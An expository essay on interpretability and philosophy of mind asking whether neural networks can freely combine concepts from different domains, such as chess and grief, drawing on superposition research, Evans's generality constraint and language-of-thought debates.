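# Modularity and Non-Combinable Concept Clusters in Neural Networks

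## Features, concepts and the question of one shared set or several

A neural network is a computer program that relies on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training process tunes until the program performs well. Because nobody writes the network's knowledge in by hand, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have to work out afterwards what a network represents and where. They usually describe the inside of a network as a set of concepts. Researchers do not yet know whether a network has one set, whose concepts it can use in any combination, or several sets, where concepts from different sets cannot be combined.

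Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, can handle both chess and grief. Earlier work summarised in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) found that models trained on written records of chess games represent the pieces' positions in a form that a simple probe (a small classifier that extracts a chosen property from a network's internal numbers) can detect. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), these representations generalise across diverse contexts and causally influence what the model does.

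Suppose a prompt describes a woman playing Black in a chess game. Her brother, who died last month, always answered king's-pawn openings with the Sicilian Defence, and since the funeral she has avoided whatever reminds her of him. Her opponent opens with the king's pawn, and the model has to predict her reply. To predict that she will avoid the Sicilian, it must combine a fact about chess (which reply makes a Sicilian) with a fact about grief (how reminders affect a mourner). A model could have both facts and still fail because it has no mechanism for combining them. It would suggest sound replies and write well about mourning, but it would not take the brother's death into account when predicting her move.

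### Activations, directions and features

A network processes its input in layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is called the layer's activation. In a language model, each layer produces one such list for each token (a word or piece of a word).

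A list of two numbers can be drawn on paper as a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of four thousand numbers is an arrow in a four-thousand-dimensional space, where lengths and angles work as they do on paper. A direction is a way such an arrow can point. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, which gives their inner product. Each neuron has its own direction, called its axis, and infinitely many other directions lie between the axes.

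That last fact matters because researchers first hoped to interpret networks one neuron at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this failed because single neurons turned out to respond to several kinds of thing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes one way this can happen without losing information. When two properties lie along the two axes of a plane, each neuron carries one property. If the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both properties. No information is lost, because the properties still lie at right angles and rotating them back restores the original.

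A feature is a property that a network represents in its activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, deliberately define a feature broadly, as a function that assigns a number to every text, such as how positive its sentiment is or whether it is about dogs. "Concept" is a narrower term from the study of human thought. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, describes concepts as the recombinable components of conscious, deliberate thought. The idea of recombination carries over to networks if we leave consciousness aside, so a concept here is a reusable representation of a thing, property or relation that can enter into more than one thought or computation. Interpretability researchers have found features for words that begin with "w", and a network may well have such a feature without ever using it as a component of anything one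 would call a thought.

How does an activation carry many features at once? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. In symbols, for an input x,

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + f_d(x)·w_d

where h(x) is the activation, each w is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is the value of one feature on that input. A text with a value of 3 for "about chess" and 1 for "sorrowful" gives three lengths of the chess direction plus one of the sorrow direction, plus whatever else is in the text.

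Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, added an image network's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's activation for a picture of both. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant for the network's activations but not for the raw pixels.

The linear representation hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover every feature. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list exceptions, among them the days of the week, which some language models represent around a circle. If the hypothesis is meant to cover only some features, it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis only has a definite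 meaning for a stated model, layer, feature and set of inputs. One of their cases shows how much the choice of feature can affect the result. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with an accuracy of only 62 to 75 per cent. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the researchers probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

### More features than dimensions

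A space of four thousand dimensions has room for only four thousand directions at right angles to each other, and language models seem to need far more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting feature directions overlap, which they named superposition. This works when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

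For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions by three arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. The inner product of any two arrows is −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, the activation is t times the first arrow, and reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero, which correctly leaves feature one at strength t and the others absent. If features one and two are both present at strength t, the readings are t/2, t/2 and −t, so the ReLU leaves the correct pair at half strength. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can then distinguish this case from one in which no features are present.

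Superposition alone can make a combination of features unavailable. In the simplest case, two features share a single line, one pointing up and the other down. Elhage and colleagues note that a network with this arrangement cannot represent both features at once. Their toy networks tended to learn it for features that never occurred together in training, which makes sense because the overlap then does no damage. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) includes a more precise proposition that, on the measure it defines, two features that are never active on the same input have zero interference, however much their directions overlap.

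Chess and grief rarely appear in the same sentence, so training could push some of their features onto opposite ends of a line. This pressure is probably weak in a large model. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so there is little need for features to share a line.

The number of features that can be active together is also limited. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be to store m features when at most k of them are active at a time. If later layers may use any decoding method, a width of about k·log(m/k) is enough. If they must read each feature with a single inner product, the required width grows almost with the square of k, and k²·log m is enough. In the second case, storing ten times as many features takes only a little more width, while having ten times as many active at once takes roughly a hundred times the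 width. This limit applies equally to all features, so it doesn't explain why the concepts of a knight and a bishop should combine when those of a knight and a bereavement do not.

### The two pictures

A model combines two concepts when it puts both into a single structured representation that later computation can use. For each pair of concepts in a given model, we can ask whether the model can combine them.

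If all concepts draw on one shared feature set, any two can be combined, within the limits on how much fits into one representation. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a similar requirement for thinkers, the generality constraint, by which anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. On the rival picture, concepts fall into clusters, and a concept can combine with any other in its own cluster but with none from a different cluster. For example, "knight" could combine with "pinned" and "widow" with "inconsolable", but no chess concept could combine with a funeral concept.

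Real models may well lie between these extremes. A model might combine concepts from the two clusters only in common pairings, or only unreliably. Some concepts, such as "losing" or "last month", might also combine with both clusters. That would not by itself join the clusters, because chess could combine with time, and time with grief, without chess combining with grief.

In this field, "cluster" can also mean a group of features whose directions lie close together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia. Under heavy compression, the word directions grouped by topic, with sports words in one place and proper names in another. This grouping reflects which words appear in the same passages. It concerns only the angles between directions, so it leaves open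 whether a network can use a sports word and a proper name together, as in a match report.

A single list of a model's features always exists, so asking whether the model has "one basis" of concepts, as people sometimes do, does not distinguish one shared set from several. Suppose one researcher compiles 5,000 directions for chess and another compiles 3,000 for emotions, both from the same layer. The combined dictionary of 8,000 directions can express every activation that either list could express alone. This is true whatever the network does with the features, and it is also true of lists learned automatically by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for that purpose. The word "basis" is also inexact here. In linear algebra, a basis of an m-dimensional space has exactly m members, and a set of features in superposition has more. Prieto and colleagues use the customary loose phrase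 "over-complete basis" for such a set.

In a hypothetical network, the first half of the activation carries chess features and the second half carries emotional ones. Later layers compute the next move from the first half alone and the tone of the prose from the second half alone. A probe can read both kinds of feature, both can be active on the same token, and no two directions overlap. Yet the brother's death never affects the move. The dispute between the two pictures is about which features later computation can use together, and a single list of directions can't settle it. Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between how a representation forms and how it is used.

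Two features that arrive at the same place also need binding, some mark of which thing plays which part, to represent how the things are related. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of describing a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector. The sum is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck.

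### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If chess and grief are "separate" in a model, this could mean that different parts of the model handle them. It could also mean that the model stores some concept twice, once for each domain, or that it cannot combine the concepts of one domain with those of the other. Evidence for one of these should not be taken as evidence for the others, though it often is.

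Separate parts of a network can contribute to the same output. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that language models handle syntax and meaning in different subspaces (sets of directions), even though the same neurons take part in both. They require a double dissociation as proof, meaning that removing either subspace impairs its own function and spares the other. Yet every grammatical sentence that also makes sense draws on both. Separate parts for chess and grief could likewise work together if a later layer reads from both.

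Combining concepts can itself lead a model to store a concept twice. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss one way a model could record whether the duck or the capybara is on top. It leaves the top animal's vector x unchanged and multiplies the bottom animal's vector y by a fixed matrix A, which turns it to new directions. The sum x + Ay then changes if the animals swap places. But "duck" now has two directions, one for each position, so a method that searches for features will list it twice. Wattenberg and Viégas call the extra copies echo features. A model with clusters that cannot be combined might also have two copies of a concept, such as one "loss" for lost games and another for lost relatives. A researcher who finds a second copy therefore cannot infer from it which kind of model it came from.

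A network can be unable to combine two concepts even if it has no separate parts and no second copies of either concept. For example, two features at opposite ends of one line share a dimension and the same neurons, and each has a single direction, but the network cannot represent both at the same time.

Sharkey and colleagues include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among their goals for interpretability. But a detector built for a concept in one cluster may miss that concept's counterpart in another. A catalogue of features would also mislead readers about what a model can do if it listed concepts side by side that the model never combines.

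## What it means for two concepts to combine

A model might combine "knight" with "funeral" only when the prompt spells the combination out, or only in pairings that were common in its training text. Whether either case counts as being able to combine the two concepts depends on what we mean by "combine" and "able". Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly about people and animals, and most of their distinctions also apply to networks.

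### Generality and systematicity

Evans introduced the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes* (Grzankowski, 2022) gives a version in which someone who can think that Sally is tall and Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and Mary is tall. Evans pictured each thought as the point where two series of thoughts cross. For the thought that Sally is tall, one series keeps Sally and varies the property, and the other keeps tallness and varies the person. A thinker with ten concepts of people and ten of properties can have a hundred such thoughts. Learning one more property adds ten, whereas a creature that stored every thought whole would have to acquire those ten one by one.

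Some systems represent things without meeting the constraint. Evans noted that the brain must in some sense represent the speed of sound and the distance between the ears to work out where a sound came from. It doesn't follow that the same system could represent the speed of light, or the distance between anything else. Grzankowski also cites the philosopher Martin Davies's example of a creature that has a detector for hawks diving on beetles but none for beetles diving on hawks. We need several words to describe what the detector responds to, but the creature can't separate the parts of that content and reuse them.

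In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn described a similar property, systematicity. They said that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others, so anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". By contrast, a traveller with a phrase book may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

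Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic because thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts, and they concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network (then the usual term for a neural network used to model the mind). *Systematicity redux* presents their challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of how the mind is built. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, a system of inner representations with discrete parts and rules for combining them, it is not an alternative to the theory Fodor and Pylyshyn already held.

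Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, treat systematicity as one version of Evans's principle, but their analysis also shows how much the two differ. Evans set a condition that any theory of thought must satisfy, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of what they took to be an observed fact. Evans also expected the thinker to know what it would be for the new thought to be true, while Fodor and Pylyshyn, as Clapp and Duhau read them, expected only that the thinker recognise the new sentence as grammatical.

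They also differ in which new thoughts have to be available. Evans requires that a thinker be able to replace one concept with any other suitable one, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples only rearrange the words already in the sentence. A mind with sealed clusters for chess and grief could be perfectly systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. It could go from "the knight attacks the bishop" to "the bishop attacks the knight", and from "the widow consoled her son" to "her son consoled the widow", because rearranging a sentence never brings in a concept from outside it. The same mind would fail Evans's test because it could not put a concept from one cluster into a thought from the other. A language model's success with reversed sentences is therefore weak evidence for a shared feature set.

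### What the constraint leaves open

Clapp and Duhau argue that the generality constraint is a template. According to the template, a subject who is able to entertain a representation is able to entertain the required number of its substitution instances. A substitution instance is the result of exchanging one part of the representation for another, as long as the result is still grammatical in the same system. Anyone who uses the constraint has to specify what "able", "entertain" and "the required number" mean.

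"Able" could mean able here and now, or able under ideal conditions. Grzankowski doesn't count it as a breach of the constraint when a thinker can't form a thought because of a blow to the head, or because the thought would be too traumatic. "Entertain" could mean recognising a sentence as grammatical or knowing what would make it true. We know roughly what it would take for "Obama passed the health care bill" to be true. "The health care bill passed Obama" is just as grammatical, but Clapp and Duhau point out that, without context, we associate no truth conditions with it. The constraint could also require a thinker to entertain every substitution instance, a reasonable range of them, or only one.

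Even ordinary adults probably fail the constraint if all three settings are demanding, but it becomes trivial if all three are lax. Clapp and Duhau imagine a creature whose inner language is a phrase book, made up of sentences that have no parts. Since there is nothing to rearrange, the creature passes Fodor and Pylyshyn's test automatically. Clapp and Duhau argue that the test has content only if we can say which combinations are grammatical without consulting the creature's abilities, which we can't do for a private inner language. Language models are easier to test in this respect, because English grammar determines which sentences are well formed regardless of what a given model can do. An experimenter can therefore list the test combinations in advance.

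Philosophers also use the constraint in different ways. Evans, and later Christopher Peacocke, used it to judge theories of human thought, counting it against a theory if it implied that people couldn't recombine their concepts. Elisabeth Camp and Peter Carruthers use it to decide whether a creature has concepts, so a bee that doesn't meet it may have none. For a network, we can put off the question of whether it really has concepts and use the constraint to measure how many of the listed combinations it can form.

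### How strong should the constraint be?

Evans exempted combinations in which the predicate is of the wrong category for the subject. On his view, someone could be able to think that two is prime without being able to think that Caesar is prime. Philosophers call sentences like "Caesar is prime" category mistakes, and they disagree about what is wrong with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes syntactic, semantic and pragmatic explanations.

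Camp rejects the exemption. One can infer from "Caesar is a prime number" that Caesar is not divisible by four, which would be odd if the sentence expressed no thought. Readers also use such inferences to understand metaphors, as when Macbeth calls life a walking shadow. Defenders reply that such sentences are grammatical but meaningless, because some terms can't sensibly take others as subjects.

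Camp's position seems stronger, at least for networks. If we excuse a model from combining concepts of different categories, we could excuse any failure to combine chess and grief by declaring them different categories. But an experimenter doesn't need to settle the matter, because some sentences draw on both domains without making a category mistake, such as "She avoids the Sicilian because her brother always played it." "The bishop is inconsolable" is a poor test sentence because a model might fail on it either because the sentence is a category mistake or because the model can't combine the two concepts.

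The best-known argument over the strength of the constraint concerns bees. Carruthers describes a bee that can represent nectar as 200 metres north of the hive and can represent the brood chamber as being above it. The bee navigates by the sun outside the hive, but relies on gravity and smell in the dark inside. It may be unable to combine the two representations, and in that case it can't represent nectar as 200 metres north of the brood chamber. On a strong version of the constraint, where every concept must combine with every other, the bee would have no concepts.

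Carruthers rejects the strong version of the generality constraint, which requires that a thinker be able to combine each concept with every other. According to *On Being Simple Minded*, a thinker needs beliefs and desires that are separate states with internal structure, and that structure must affect what the states cause. These conditions don't require every part to fit with every other. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, considers several versions of the constraint and argues that the well-motivated ones support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. He accepts a weak version, which requires only that a concept combine with some others. *The generality of particular thought* also argues for a weaker version over the strong one. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, replies to Carruthers that honeybees do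 not satisfy the constraint and that we have no convincing grounds for crediting them with concepts. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) applies the strong version to whole theories of mind and argues that an entirely modular mind could not satisfy it.

Contrary to both Carruthers and the defenders of the strong version, Clapp and Duhau say that the bee doesn't violate even the strong constraint, because it has two representational systems, each with its own grammar. "Nectar north of the brood chamber" is not a sentence of either system, so the constraint doesn't require the bee to be able to entertain it. They make a similar reply to the philosopher Richard Heck, who argued that beliefs meet the constraint and visual perceptions don't. Duhau had already criticised Heck's argument in *Conceptuality and Generality* (2009).

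This reply may well show that the bee breaks no rule, but the bee still can't form the mixed representation. The reply also makes the strong constraint very hard to fail, since anyone who finds a gap between two groups of concepts can say that the groups belong to different systems. We can describe the same possible and impossible combinations in a network as either one system that fails the constraint or two systems that each pass it. The weak version may be the right test for whether a bee has concepts, but we can't use it to determine whether a model has one shared set of concepts or several, because a network with ten sealed clusters would pass it easily.

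Jacob Beck found a different kind of gap in recombination. Many animals estimate amounts without counting. Weiskopf (2020), in *The architecture of higher thought*, describes this analogue magnitude system and how it follows Weber's law, which says that the ability to tell two amounts apart depends on their ratio. Suppose a pigeon needs a ratio of at least 5 to 4. It can represent 40 pecks as fewer than 50, and 48 as fewer than 60. If we swap the larger numbers, the pigeon can still represent 40 as fewer than 60, but 48 and 50 are too close for it to tell apart. Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, holds that states with conceptual content must be able to recombine, and argues that analogue magnitude states don't meet this requirement.

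One objection is that the pigeon never had a concept of exactly 48. If its concepts are blurred, such as "roughly fifty", then 48 and 50 fall under the same concept, and the failed comparison didn't swap one concept for another. Those blurred concepts might recombine freely. Similarly, a researcher whose list of concepts is finer than the network's will find failures that clusters don't cause. Even if Beck is right, the pigeon's failures don't look like the result of clusters. The pigeon can compare 48 with 60 and 40 with 50, but not 48 with 50, and no division of the four numbers into sealed groups would predict that pattern.

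### Combining with and without a prompt

A creature may be able to combine two concepts only in certain circumstances. Camp distinguishes spontaneous recombination, in which a thinker combines concepts on its own initiative, from a more limited kind that depends on a suitable stimulus. Camp suggests that people can combine concepts spontaneously, while most other animals can do so only in response to such a stimulus.

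Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, divides each of these in two. The most limited animal can think that a wolf is present only when it perceives signs of a wolf here and now. A slightly more capable one can see a fresh track and think that a wolf was here earlier. A third can think of the wolf whatever it is perceiving, but only in combinations that it has learned or was born with. An animal with what Danón calls robust spontaneous recombination can also form combinations that are new to it.

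A language model always responds to a prompt, so it has no exact equivalent of an animal thinking of wolves unprompted. But the distinctions suggest useful tests. A prompt stating that the Sicilian Defence reminds the woman of her brother already supplies most of the combination. If one paragraph describes her brother's chess habits and another describes her behaviour since the funeral, the model has to connect them itself. Even then, if its training text included many bereaved chess players, a correct answer may only show that it has learned a familiar pairing.

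Danón sets aside the question of which concepts combine with which but takes it up elsewhere, describing concepts that a creature can't separate from a particular partner. California ground squirrel pups raised in a laboratory, with no experience of snakes, approach them as cautiously as adults do. Perhaps a squirrel can't think of a snake without thinking of it as dangerous. It could still apply "dangerous" to hawks and dogs, so only its concept of a snake would be tied to its partner. The reverse could happen in fur seals, where a pup may be unable to hear its mother's call without thinking of her, although it can think of her asleep or eating. The tie seems looser in baboons, which may be unable to think of another troop member without giving it some rank, though the rank can change.

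None of this evidence is strong. Squirrels always treat snakes as dangerous, but this doesn't show that they can't do otherwise. To find out, someone would have to give squirrels good reason to think a snake is harmless, for instance by letting them watch other animals play with it, and see whether the squirrels stayed afraid.

### A working definition

We say a network can combine concepts A and B in a given structure, such as "x is F" or "x reminds y of z", if, on at least some inputs from a stated range, it forms a representation that contains both concepts, marks the place of each in the structure, and affects later computation accordingly. The range of inputs defines what "able" means, and the effect on later computation defines what "entertain" means. We leave the number of substitutions open because we want to measure it.

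The table covers six concepts, three from chess and three from mourning, in a hypothetical network with two sealed clusters. It shows which pairs the network can combine.

| | knight | pin | opening | widow | funeral | condolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **knight** | – | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| **pin** | yes | – | yes | no | no | no |
| **opening** | yes | yes | – | no | no | no |
| **widow** | no | no | no | – | yes | yes |
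| **funeral** | no | no | no | yes | – | yes |
| **condolence** | no | no | no | yes | yes | – |

Each pair appears twice, once on each side of the diagonal, so the 30 off-diagonal cells represent 15 distinct pairs. Each of the two clusters allows 3 pairs, for a total of 6, and the other 9 are blocked. With one shared set, all 15 would be available.

In general, N concepts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If they fall into k sealed clusters of equal size, each cluster has N/k members and allows (N/k)(N/k − 1)/2 pairs. Multiplying by k and dividing by the total gives the fraction of pairs that the network can combine:

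(N/k − 1)/(N − 1)

For N = 6 and k = 2 this is 2/5, or 6 pairs out of 15. When N is large the fraction is close to 1/k, so a network with ten equal clusters could combine only about a tenth of its pairs. Unequal clusters block fewer pairs than equal ones. A cluster of 5,000 chess concepts and one of 3,000 emotion concepts would block 15 million pairs and leave about 53 per cent available. Clustering blocks a larger share of thoughts that need three concepts than of those that need two. Six concepts form 20 possible triples, and the two clusters in the table allow only 2 of them.

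If a seventh concept, "losing", combines with all six, there are 21 pairs, of which 12 are available and the same 9 are blocked. Combinability therefore need not be transitive. For example, "knight" and "funeral" each combine with "losing" but not with each other.

A bridging concept like this can make the clusters look less separate than they are. Suppose the chess cluster computes from the position that the woman is losing, and the mourning cluster uses "losing" to predict that she will feel worse. The position on the board has affected a prediction about her grief, although no representation contained both a knight and a funeral. Only the information in "losing" passes between the clusters, so her predicted mood can't depend on which piece she lost or which opening led to the position. An experimenter could test for this by changing the chess details while keeping her equally far behind.

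When a model combines concepts only some of the time, the clusters in the table depend on the accuracy we require before writing "yes". Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly when they pair two chess concepts, and 70 per cent when they pair chess with mourning, where guessing would give 50. The table has two clusters if we require 90 per cent, but one shared set if we require 60. It is better to report the percentages, along with how common each pairing is in ordinary text, since rarity alone could explain part of the difference.

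### Four ways to fail

Suppose a model reads about the woman whose brother always played the Sicilian and wrongly predicts that she will play it as usual. We can't tell from the prediction alone what caused the error.

The chess and grief concepts may never have been active together. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that two features at opposite ends of one line can't be active at the same time. A long passage about a funeral might also leave the chess features inactive. Probes for both concepts, run on prompts that mention both, would show whether the two are active together, as long as the probes work as well on these prompts as on prompts that mention only one concept.

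The concepts may instead be active without being bound together. For example, if one player has lost a brother and the opponent has just become an aunt, a model might have "bereaved", "Black" and "White" all active without representing which player is bereaved. We can test for binding by swapping the two players' histories and checking whether the model's prediction changes accordingly. Experiments on binding in language models look for the marker that would link each history to the right player.

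A model can also bind the concepts correctly and then fail to use the result. It can correctly answer questions about whose brother died, what he played and what his sister has avoided since, while the part of the model that predicts moves doesn't use this information. This would not meet Carruthers's requirement that a state's structure affect what the state causes. To detect this failure, a researcher could alter the representation inside the network so that the other player is the one in mourning, then check whether the answer to "who is in mourning?" changes while the predicted move stays the same. The story must leave no doubt about the right move, because a model that used the information but inferred that she had got over her loss would also predict the Sicilian.

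Finally, the model may be able to combine the concepts but never do so. Fodor and Pylyshyn drew on Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker's knowledge of a language makes possible in principle, and performance, which also depends on factors such as memory and attention. A model that ignores the brother when asked for a move immediately might take him into account when asked to reason about the player first. Further training might have the same effect, but it would then be hard to tell whether the training had revealed an ability or created one. A few clear successes on new combinations are enough to show that a model can combine two concepts, but even many failures may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

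## The argument for several languages of thought

Philosophy of mind offers a possible independent reason to expect a model's failures to combine chess with grief, which would make them easier to interpret. If thinking takes place in an inner language, and different parts of a mind use different ones, one part may be unable to use another's concepts.

### Thinking in an inner language

Jerry Fodor gave this hypothesis its best-known form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, describes Fodor's inner language as a formal language, like those of logic and programming, that the mind processes much as a digital computer processes code. Fodor thought it was distinct from English or any other public language, and that people need it to learn a public language. The general idea is much older than computers, and Piccinini finds a version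 of it in William of Ockham's writing from 1323.

An inner language would make reasoning a mechanical operation on symbols. Suppose a mind holds one sentence meaning that the Sicilian reminds the woman of her brother, and another meaning that she avoids whatever reminds her of her brother. A simple rule can match the part the two sentences share and derive that she avoids the Sicilian. The rule works without access to the symbols' meanings, but only if both sentences use the same symbol for "reminds her of her brother". If one part of the mind wrote this as R and another as Q, the rule would not apply.

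Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend a less demanding version of the hypothesis. Unlike Fodor, they don't claim that the basic symbols are innate, and they look for language-like codes in perception and in animals as well as in human reasoning. They list six properties of such a code:

1. Discrete constituents. We can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the other parts intact. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
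2. Role-filler independence. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same John and the same role of lover, whoever fills it.
3. Predicate–argument structure. The code applies a predicate to a subject, as in "John smokes", and the result is true or false. A single neuron that fires when John smokes would not count, because it has no such parts.
4. Logical operators, such as "not", "and", "or" and "if".
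5. Inferential promiscuity. The mind can use the representations in inference automatically, without help from a public language.
6. Abstract conceptual content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general without specifying any particular shape or colour.

A code can have some of these properties without the others, but the hypothesis is that they tend to occur together. Evidence for two of them in some part of a mind should therefore make the rest more likely there. In a reply to their critics, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say they are unsure whether the six properties define a language of thought or are effects of some deeper mechanism.

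### From several codes to isolated clusters

The six listed properties do not imply that a mind has only one language of thought. In *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought*, Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022) suggest that inner languages may differ between perception, thought and the control of movement, and between species. Two systems could have all six properties and still differ in their basic symbols or the rules for combining them. Other systems could have only some of the properties.

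This becomes an argument for isolated clusters if we add two premises, the last two below:

1. Several subsystems of a mind have language-like codes.
2. These codes differ in their basic symbols or in their rules.
3. Without a translation, items from different codes cannot combine.
4. Some of the translations are missing.

If all four are true, some of the mind's concepts cannot combine with others. These failures would form clusters, rather than scattered gaps, only if most of one code could not be translated into another.

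Some of the best evidence for a language-like code outside deliberate thought comes from object files, the representations the visual system uses to track individual things. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues review experiments in which people follow a few moving items among many. People can keep tracking an item while its colour changes, or after they forget its colour. They also forget an object's colour and orientation independently, and sometimes misremember one object's feature as belonging to another. These results suggest that an object file has separate parts, and that the same "red" can attach to any object. Object files also seem to have abstract content. After people see a picture of an apple on one of several moving objects, they respond faster to the word "apple" if it appears on the same object.

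Quick, unreflective judgements also provide evidence. Kurdi and Dunham told people that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. People's automatic attitudes depended on which shape then appeared, as if they had applied an if–then rule. If they had only formed associations, they would have linked Ibbonif to both words and ended up neutral about him. The case for a language-like code in the control of movement is much weaker, and Mandelbaum and colleagues report little consensus about it.

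The codes probably differ in vocabulary. Mandelbaum and colleagues suggest that perception can represent colours but not the property of being democratic, and they find little evidence that perception has operators such as "not" and "or". It is harder to tell whether the rules differ. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think object tracking and fast reasoning probably use different basic symbols, but say nobody knows whether the two combine their symbols differently. Species may differ more than subsystems do. Some wasps and bees can draw simple inferences about order or number, but many different inner languages would support those inferences.

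A difference in vocabulary is weak evidence by itself for separate languages. Chess commentators and grief counsellors use different words, but both speak English, and one English sentence can contain words from both.

The premise about translation is also too strong. Combining two items requires some process that can take in both, and translation is only one way to provide it. Bilingual people often switch languages in the middle of a sentence, and a listener who knows both languages can follow them without translating. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues give a more abstract example. From "A or B" and "not A", a reasoner can derive B even if A and B are maps, since the rule depends only on the logical operators.

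But this kind of combination can be shallow. A shared "and" could join "the knight is pinned" to "the widow is inconsolable" even if neither clause could contain a concept from the other. To predict the woman's move, a mind needs a single thought that includes the Sicilian among the things she avoids.

The premise that some translations are missing has the least support. Mandelbaum and colleagues say only that it is unknown how many of one system's concepts, such as vision's representations of shape, can interface directly with other systems. Infants may provide an example of a missing translation. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed infants a duck that came out from behind a screen and went back, then a ball that did the same. Twelve-month-olds expected two objects behind the screen, but ten-month-olds did not. In a later experiment, even four-month-olds succeeded at a similar task if they first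 saw what each object was for, such as a marker drawing or a knife cutting.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that the younger infants' object files already contain each object's kind, but that the system for reasoning about hidden objects doesn't use this information unless something makes it salient. If so, the infants could probably already translate the information between the two systems, since a short demonstration was enough to get them to use it. Xu, in a commentary on their article, argues that infants may not yet have concepts such as "duck" and "ball" at ten months, and that learning words may help to create them. In that case, the object files would have contained no information about kinds to translate.

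Visual illusions seem to reveal a more permanent barrier. It keeps a belief from changing what a person sees, but the person can still combine the two in a thought. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and relevance*, points out that they still look unequal to someone who has measured them, because vision has no access to the measurement. The same person can nevertheless think "these lines look unequal, but they are equal", which combines what they see with what they measured.

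Mandelbaum and colleagues also posit a common code that lets different mental faculties communicate. If a mind has many inner languages, such a code reduces the number of translators it needs. Translating directly between every pair of k languages takes k(k − 1) one-way translators, while translating into and out of a common code takes 2k. For ten languages, that is 90 translators compared with 20. A mind with a common code could have many inner languages and no isolated clusters.

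The common code might still lose detail. Weiskopf notes that when thought re-encodes something perception represents, it can discard information about exact appearance. Vision and thought might then share "red" but not the particular shade.

Inferential promiscuity doesn't rule out isolation either, even though Mandelbaum and colleagues say that it applies especially across content domains. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues distinguish whether a representation is usable for inference from whether a module's boundaries limit access to it. A sentence in the visual system's code could have the right form for inference even if no other system could access it. So the six properties don't settle whether a language-like code is isolated.

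### Modules and free recombination

How far human thought could fall into clusters depends on how much of the mind is modular. Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) characterised modules by nine typical features. According to *Modularity in cognition*, these include speed, automatic operation, specialisation in one domain and encapsulation, which means that a module cannot access most of the information in the rest of the mind. Weiskopf explains that Fodor's modules handle perception, action and language. The rest is central cognition, where people form beliefs and make decisions, and where any belief may be relevant to any other. On this view, vision might have a private code, but thoughts about chess and grief would both belong to central cognition, with no module boundary between them.

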